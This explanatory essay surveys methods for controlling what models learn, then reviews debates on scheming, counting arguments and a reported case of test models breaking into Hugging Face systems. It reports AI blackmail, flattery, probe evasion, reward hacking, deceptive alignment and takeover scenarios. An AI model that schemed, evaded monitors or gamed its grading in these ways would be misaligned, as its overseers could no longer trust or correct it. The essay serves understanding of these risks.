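*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its 800-million-parameter model has separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could give a vaccine laboratory a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. Training a separate model on filtered data for each of the five versions tested would take five times as much computation.

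The researchers measured each version by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary training run that would give the same loss on a subject. In a smaller test on children's stories, the ratio averaged 0.95 for topics the researchers kept, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. For one of the deleted topics, it was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the filtered model. Even a model with no knowledge of a topic would have a ratio well above zero, because much of the loss on any text depends on general knowledge of the language.

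When the researchers labelled only half of the training data for the larger model, the average ratio for deleted subjects was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering. With complete labels, however, routing did about as well as the simpler method of training a model without the sensitive subjects and then adding a separate LoRA module for each one. Routing was still better at combining several subjects in one version.

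In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on the deleted subject fell further behind as size increased. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this trend continues in frontier models, or whether later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would weaken the separation. No such method can cleanly remove a harmful ability that relies on the same knowledge as a useful one. Developers must also decide before pretraining what they may later want to delete, so they cannot use the method on problems they did not foresee, such as the goblins.

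### Networks with few connections

Gradient routing determines where a network stores something but leaves the mechanism to training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restrict the mechanism itself. After each step of AdamW, they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually keep fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand is nonzero in their sparsest models. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread one concept over many units.

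The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has nine connections. In the first layer, one unit detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. Deleting this circuit from the full model ruins the model's performance on the task.

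A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and uses a high average to detect a list inside another list. One opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2. But two in forty tokens give only 0.05, which is lower than the average for one in ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

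Limiting the network's connections made the flaw in the bracket circuit visible but did not prevent it, because gradient descent still determined which algorithm the network learned.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. OpenAI's researchers think these models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. The circuits for harder tasks are also less tidy, and even the simple ones took about a day each to interpret. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes finding more efficient training methods and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

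For the second approach, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators, called bridges, that convert its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to produce the other type. Researchers could build a bridged model to cover just a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception, which would take much less work than explaining a whole frontier model.

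Since then, researchers have made more progress in interpreting sparse models than in enlarging them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in a small dense model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, says it is still difficult to keep these networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

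### Writing the weights from a specification

Hanada set the three numbers of an AND unit by hand. Language models can now do the same for networks with thousands of weights. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude a fixed architecture and a plain-language description of a task. Claude wrote a short program that sets every weight without training data or gradient steps.

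Because the weights are mostly small whole numbers or short fractions, the researchers could prove that 12 of 15 networks are correct for every possible input within stated limits. One of the 12 calculates the day of the week. At first it was off by a day for every date because Claude had written 4 instead of 5 for one constant. Changing that constant fixed it.

For ten of the tasks, the researchers also trained networks with the same architecture, after tuning settings such as the learning rate. The table compares accuracy on six of those tasks.

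| Task | Written | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a card number is valid | 100% | 49.3–51.0% |
| Day of the week, in centuries absent from training | 100% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Roman numerals from 1000, after training on 1 to 999 | 100% | 0% |
| Detect check in chess | 100% | 88.9–89.1% |
| Choose a route for network traffic | 100% | 98.2–98.5% |
| Check a completed Sudoku | 100% | 100% |

The first two trained networks did no better than guessing, for different reasons. A card number is valid if its digits add up to a multiple of 10 after a simple transformation of every second digit. Knowing 15 of the 16 digits of a random number does not help predict whether it is valid, because the last digit can still make it valid or invalid. No partial version of the rule is better than chance, so training has almost no slope to follow, and using more than 10 million examples did not help.

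In the calendar task, the training dates came from only two centuries, so the inputs for other centuries were always zero. A weight's slope includes its input as a factor, so the weights on those inputs had zero slope. Entering the century as a single number gave every weight a nonzero slope, but the network still failed, because dates from two centuries do not determine the rule for the others.

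Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the comparison "is not symmetric", because Claude reads the rule while gradient descent gets only examples of it. The results show what examples can leave out when a rule exists, not that writing networks could replace training them. The researchers also point out that an ordinary program is simpler than a network for a standalone rule. A written network makes sense mainly as an exact part of a larger system that also has learned parts.

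Claude was also reliable on new rules. The researchers generated 30 specifications with random details, such as invented calendars and tax schedules, and gave each to a fresh Claude session. They proved that 25 of the first attempts were exact, and the five tax networks were within 11 cents at every whole-dollar amount tested. But all of these tasks have a complete written rule. Nobody has such a rule for holding a helpful conversation or telling a good proof from a bad one, which is why developers train networks on examples.

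### Training against an internal measurement

Engineers may be able to choose what a model learns from each example, a middle course between accepting whatever training produces and writing the network by hand. Goodfire calls its programme for doing this "intentional design" and sets it out in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

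The essay gives the example of a text that does simple mathematics in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts would make a model better at mathematics but also make it talk like a pirate. Researchers can compare the gradient with labelled directions in the model's activations, such as "pirate speech", to see in advance which features the text would strengthen. An engineer, or another model following written principles, would then choose to strengthen the mathematics but not the pirate speech.

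According to the essay, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the same thing another way. The failed gradient deletion in the Qwen experiment is consistent with this. Goodfire says other algorithms succeed by not working against gradient descent, and lists preventative steering, concept ablation and gradient routing among its inspirations. So far, Goodfire's techniques shape fairly simple behaviours.

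A common objection is that training against an internal measurement can make the measurement unreliable. Suppose engineers use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect hallucination. The model's tendency to hallucinate is h₁ + h₂, but the probe measures only h₁. If the training data reward a total of 1 and the engineers penalise the probe's reading, the loss is lowest at h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. The probe then reads zero while the model hallucinates as much as before, so the engineers can no longer use it as a warning signal.

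Goodfire accepts that simple versions have this problem. In its work on hallucination, the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, and its readings serve as a reward for reinforcement learning. Training can change the text the model writes but not how the frozen copy processes that text. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucination over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucination in the trained model. But because the probe's readings are a reward, a model could still learn to write false statements that the probe misses.

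*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that the training method matters. Probes for toxic language stayed informative when their readings guided preference training, but the model partly evaded them when the researchers used them as a penalty during fine-tuning on toxic text. New probes trained afterwards were highly accurate in both cases, so the activations still contained information about toxicity. The researchers could not tell whether preference training had removed the toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the output.

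Developers would also like to use interpretability as an independent check on finished models, but the check isn't independent if the same tools shaped the training. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. This would help only if the second set detects problems that the first misses. Gradient routing largely avoids the problem because it puts no internal measurement into the score.

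### The gap to frontier-scale training

None of these experiments comes close to the size of a frontier model such as Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Method | Largest network in these experiments |
|---|---|
| Preventative steering | 14 billion parameters |
| Deleting directions during fine-tuning | 14 billion parameters |
| Gradient routing | 5 billion parameters |
| Weight-sparse training | tens of millions of nonzero weights |
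| Writing weights from a specification | about 195,000 weights |

The methods that constrain a network most are also the furthest from use at frontier scale. Steering and deletion need only a small change to an existing fine-tuning run, so a developer could try them on a large model at little expense. Gradient routing has to be in place from the start of pretraining, and Roland and colleagues expect that frontier developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity. Training a weight-sparse model at frontier scale would take a hundred times as much computation, even by the lower estimate.

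## Does indirect control make advanced AI uncontrollable?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. A large part of their case rests on how gradient descent works. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, restates the argument as a series of premises. With the role of training spelled out, they are roughly these:

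1. AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers design the training process but not the mechanisms that come out of it.
2. Training keeps whatever mechanisms earn a good score.
3. The AI therefore ends up with a tangle of drives that differ from the ones its makers intended.
4. The difference becomes dangerous as the AI becomes more capable. A superintelligence could take over the world and reshape it to suit its own drives, leaving almost nothing that people value.

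Few researchers dispute the claims that AI is grown and that training keeps whatever works, which are both about gradient descent. The claim about drives is only partly about gradient descent. When several motives would earn the same score, the score doesn't determine which one the AI learns, but the data or the implicit bias of training might. The claim therefore needs evidence about which motives training favours. The claim about danger also assumes that the AI will plan towards long-term outcomes, that it will be able to overcome all resistance, and that nobody will have corrected it by then.

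To illustrate the claim about drives, an online supplement to the book describes an AI that learns to paint a barn red. The AI might come to favour smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Any of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to end up with a mixture of them.

*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* accepts that current models are helpful to most users most of the time. It argues that an AI with stranger drives would also be helpful in ordinary cases, so unusual cases are more informative. Its examples of unusual cases include blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and flattery by ChatGPT.

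Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that such behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien. They have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their view fits Anthropic's conclusion that Claude 4 misbehaved by following patterns from pretraining. But their view is not very reassuring, because a superintelligence with ordinary human failings could also do enormous harm.

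Barnett and colleagues also object that no amount of good behaviour seems to count against the theory. A plot to poison everyone would explain why a coworker brought cookies to the office, but nobody would believe in the plot without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares discount a chatbot's friendliness because training selected for it. That justifies giving the friendliness less weight, but not ignoring it. As Carlsmith says, anyone who treats a model's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence should also count its good behaviour there.

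### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception, which Yudkowsky and Soares see as a warning about AI training. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the book's supplements, they describe natural selection and training as optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour is right. In *AI is found, not designed*, Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, calls them basically the same process, a local search that moves towards better results in small steps.

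The two processes also differ in ways that matter to the argument.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | A genome of about 750 megabytes | Every parameter, 758 gigabytes of them in *K2-Horizon*'s flagship |
| What it responds to | Survival and reproduction | Human text, then demonstrations and rewards |
| Who can intervene | Nobody | Engineers, who can test the result, change the training and start again |

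Both sides appeal to the difference in size. Barnett and colleagues point out that the genome contains nothing a person learns during life, so natural selection could influence people's motives only coarsely, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. They think human learning is a closer parallel to gradient descent, and that it usually works as intended. For example, someone who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

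Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a genome is too small to hold complete instructions for lying, so genes that made people really care about honesty were a compact way to make them seem honest. But gradient descent can train a vast number of conversational patterns into a model, so it can produce honest-looking replies without a general concern for honesty.

Direct access to every parameter makes behaviour easier to shape in the situations that training covers, but it does not determine behaviour elsewhere. Liao and Liang's models, for example, fitted their training documents but responded differently to edited ones. Spare capacity does not mean that a network learns every case separately, since gradient descent is still somewhat biased toward simple solutions, as Yudkowsky and Soares accept.

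The training data give a stronger reason to doubt the comparison with natural selection. Natural selection could not have made people care about genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. Carlsmith argues that a language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they grant that human data make human concepts more salient, but they don't expect an AI to pursue those concepts in the sense people intend.

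Carlsmith agrees that understanding a concept differs from caring about it. The experiments with documents about Claude's constitution show that texts about good conduct can change a model's behavior, but OpenAI's weaker results show that the effect is unreliable.

### Breeding without genetics

Some critics of the book think training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, because somebody decides which traits to keep. People bred reliable wheat, cattle and sheepdogs for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. They chose the plants and animals that did best, watched the offspring and repeated the process. *Machine Pastoralism* likewise compares adjusting a network's weights to animal husbandry, and describes each new model as part of a lineage.

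Breeding shows that people can get dependable behaviour from a mechanism they do not understand. Breeding also has side effects, such as breathing problems in dogs bred for flat faces. Engineers are better placed than breeders because they can copy a model, test the copies in thousands of situations and return to an earlier checkpoint. Barnett and colleagues credit this kind of iteration with making OpenAI's models much more responsive to instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

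The comparison with animal breeding is weaker for systems that plan. A puppy inclined to bite will eventually bite someone, and the breeder can then choose a different puppy. The puppy doesn't know what the breeder is looking for, so it doesn't hide its tendency to bite in order to be bred from. A model that understands its training could hide its tendencies in a similar way. People have also stayed far more capable than the animals they keep. *Machine Pastoralism* asks how large that gap has to be for people to stay in control, but nobody knows the answer.

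Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a period before an AI could defeat humanity and a period after. They argue that engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but that those methods have to work on the first attempt in the second. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the two. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range where people can notice problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares's book answers that a slow transition hardly matters if people still plan to control an AI that could defeat them, just as it hardly matters how slowly a dragon grows up if people plan to enslave the adult.

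A gradual transition helps only if earlier systems show the faults that would matter in later ones. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within days. By contrast, the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on insecure code did well on ordinary questions and misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled that code. Nothing suggests that the models were hiding this on purpose. A system that deliberately hid its faults would be harder to correct by trial and error, so whether advanced AI can be controlled depends a good deal on how likely training is to produce such a system.

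### Do most successful goals lead to scheming?

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Other researchers often call this deceptive alignment.

The main argument that training could produce a scheming model is a counting argument. A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. If training rewards it for collecting gold coins, it has to value the coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer can value paperclips, staples or happiness in the distant future, because any of these goals gives it a reason to do well in training and pursue that goal later. Many more schemers than non-schemers therefore earn a high reward, so training will probably produce a schemer.

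Carlsmith does not accept the argument in this strict form, because training may favour one kind of model over another. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, you still can't predict where Bob will eat without knowing which food he prefers. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason why training would avoid it.

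Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, which he described as a gut estimate. The estimate applies to a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has gone through ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning on long, varied, real-world tasks.

Carlsmith also gives reasons why scheming might fail. Training continues to change a schemer's weights even while the schemer performs well. Carlsmith imagines someone who stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps altering every neuron to improve the stacking. By the end, that person might no longer care about the charity. A schemer's goal could likewise drift without affecting its reward.

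### The case against counting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) apply the same reasoning to a question that researchers have already answered, which is whether training produces networks that learn general rules or networks that only memorise their training examples. A network that has learned a general rule must give particular answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised its examples can give any answers. There are therefore far more networks that memorise, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce one.

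A neural network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition learned to answer new questions, even though very few of the possible combinations of answers are entirely right. There are 100 million possible questions, so almost 100 million were unseen. Each has 19,999 possible answers, so for just two unseen questions, only about one in 400 million pairs of answers is entirely right.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues changed the loss to reward mistakes on held-out examples, and found networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids these networks, even though they often lie close to the ones that SGD finds.

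Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to treat every possible outcome as equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) explains the difficulty with an old puzzle about a circle. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle, then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The probability that this line is longer than a side of the triangle is

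- 1/3 if one picks the two ends of the line at random;
- 1/2 if one picks a random distance from the centre, along a radius;
- 1/4 if one picks the midpoint of the line at random inside the circle.

A "random" goal has no definite meaning until someone says how it is picked. The proportion of possible goals that are bad also depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and gradient descent does not pick from a list of goals.

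Hubinger, whose earlier work introduced deceptive alignment, replies that Belrose and Pope made a basic mathematical mistake. Several defenders of counting say that the count should be of settings of the weights, not of the functions they compute. Suppose the weights hold 20 bits. If a general rule takes up 5 bits, the other 15 can have any values, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings. If memorising the examples takes up 10 bits, the other 10 are free, which gives 1,024 settings. Settings that encode the rule outnumber those that memorise the examples by 32 to 1, so this kind of count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

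The corrected count does not show that training will favor bad goals over the intended one. For that, bad goals would have to occupy more settings in total than the intended goal, weighted by how readily training reaches each setting, and nobody has measured this for a language model. Carlsmith doubts that a simpler goal would free up much of a model's capacity. If a trillion-parameter model devotes 1% of its capacity to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes up a millionth of the whole. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning needed for scheming outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

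A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay cites CoinRun as evidence that indirect control can work. Moving the coin in a small share of the levels was enough to teach most agents to seek it, even though countless strange rules would have fitted those levels equally well. Another comment replies that a CoinRun agent cannot scheme, so its success is weak evidence about a model that can.

The comparison with memorising also fails in an important way, because a schemer would pass the tests that reveal memorising. Researchers know that networks generalise because they test them on new examples, and a network that had only memorised would fail those tests.

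Belrose and Pope also doubt that models will scheme because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly. A schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on subtle evidence that it could escape, which makes scheming harder to learn. However, the models that misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their training data show that a small cue can have a large effect.

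Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a separate goal inside it. To them, a "goal" is only a convenient summary of how a system behaves. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system considered vastly more plans, it might tell staff to clean the operating room forever instead of operating, because that would exploit a quirk of the classifier, but it would not start blackmailing the management. Belrose and Pope accept that their view leaves open which learned patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations, which is also the practical question in goal misgeneralization.

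Belrose and Pope estimate the probability of scheming at 0.1% or less. Their estimate covers future AI systems in general, whereas Carlsmith's 25% assumes a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation. This difference in scope explains part of the gap, but most of it comes from a disagreement about what training favours.

### How exact do an AI's motives have to be?

Carlsmith accepts that current methods will probably give AI systems somewhat alien motives, but denies that this makes disaster certain. If an AI reshaped the whole future to satisfy its own values, a small error in those values could be ruinous. Carlsmith proposes that developers avoid building such an AI and aim for one that follows instructions and rejects any chance to deceive people or seize power. Its motives would not have to match human values exactly, as long as they led it to reject every such chance.

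Image classifiers are a partial parallel. Changes too small for a person to notice can make them mislabel a picture, but they are still reliable enough for many practical uses. The reliability a system needs depends on the stakes. A model that rejects a harmful option 99.99% of the time takes it, on average, once in 10,000 opportunities. That rate may be acceptable if the harm is a rude reply, but not if it is an action that nobody can undo.

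Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction is a better near-term target than one with perfect values, but expect attempts to build a correctable AI to fail. Carlsmith admits that an AI with any long-term aims might look for a harmful action that its principles do not quite exclude, and that it would be harder to predict how alien motives apply in a new situation. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people, and hopes to use less capable models for safety research first.

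### Who is responsible for what a model does?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The National's editorial *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) held that the AI systems had behaved exactly as people designed them to. Anika Collier Navaroli argues in *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) that humanlike descriptions of AI distract from companies' responsibility for flaws in their systems. *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to the AI industry's habit of reading intentions into what models do.

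Other commentators thought "rogue" was partly apt. In an AIhub discussion (2026), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich said the word fits in the sense that people can lose control of a program, as they have with old computer viruses that still circulate. In *Going rogue*, Häggström called the break-in the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching dangerous levels of ability. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best engineers still do not know how to prevent one.

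The word "designed" is misleading. OpenAI's engineers designed the training process and the test conditions, but gradient descent produced the mechanisms that led to the break-in. This does not excuse the company. In the same discussion, Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen compared the company to someone who takes an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash and then blames the dog when it bites a child. The owner did not design the dog either, but chose where to take it and which leash to use.

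Developers make similar decisions about which tools a model can use, who monitors it and when to stop a test. Dietterich said that decades of work on safety-critical systems have taught engineers never to leave automation entirely alone, and to build a human organisation around it that looks for failures before they cause serious trouble. A company can do this without understanding the model's weights, but it has to know enough about how the model might fail so that it can watch for the right things.

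### Judgments from late 2026

Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that claim in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and was not sure that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

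If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, it will rise as those abilities grow, unless training or safeguards improve too. METR's assessment is therefore compatible with a much more pessimistic view of the next few years. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of reinforcement learning from human feedback, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

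Christiano's argument starts from reward hacking, which developers have already seen, and doesn't depend on an estimate of how many goals would fit the training data. But cheating on a test is not an attempt to take control, so the argument also has to explain how one could lead to the other. In one possibility Carlsmith describes, a model that cares only about its reward might deceive people, or even try to escape their control, if that were the best way to get the reward, especially if it was trained on long tasks.
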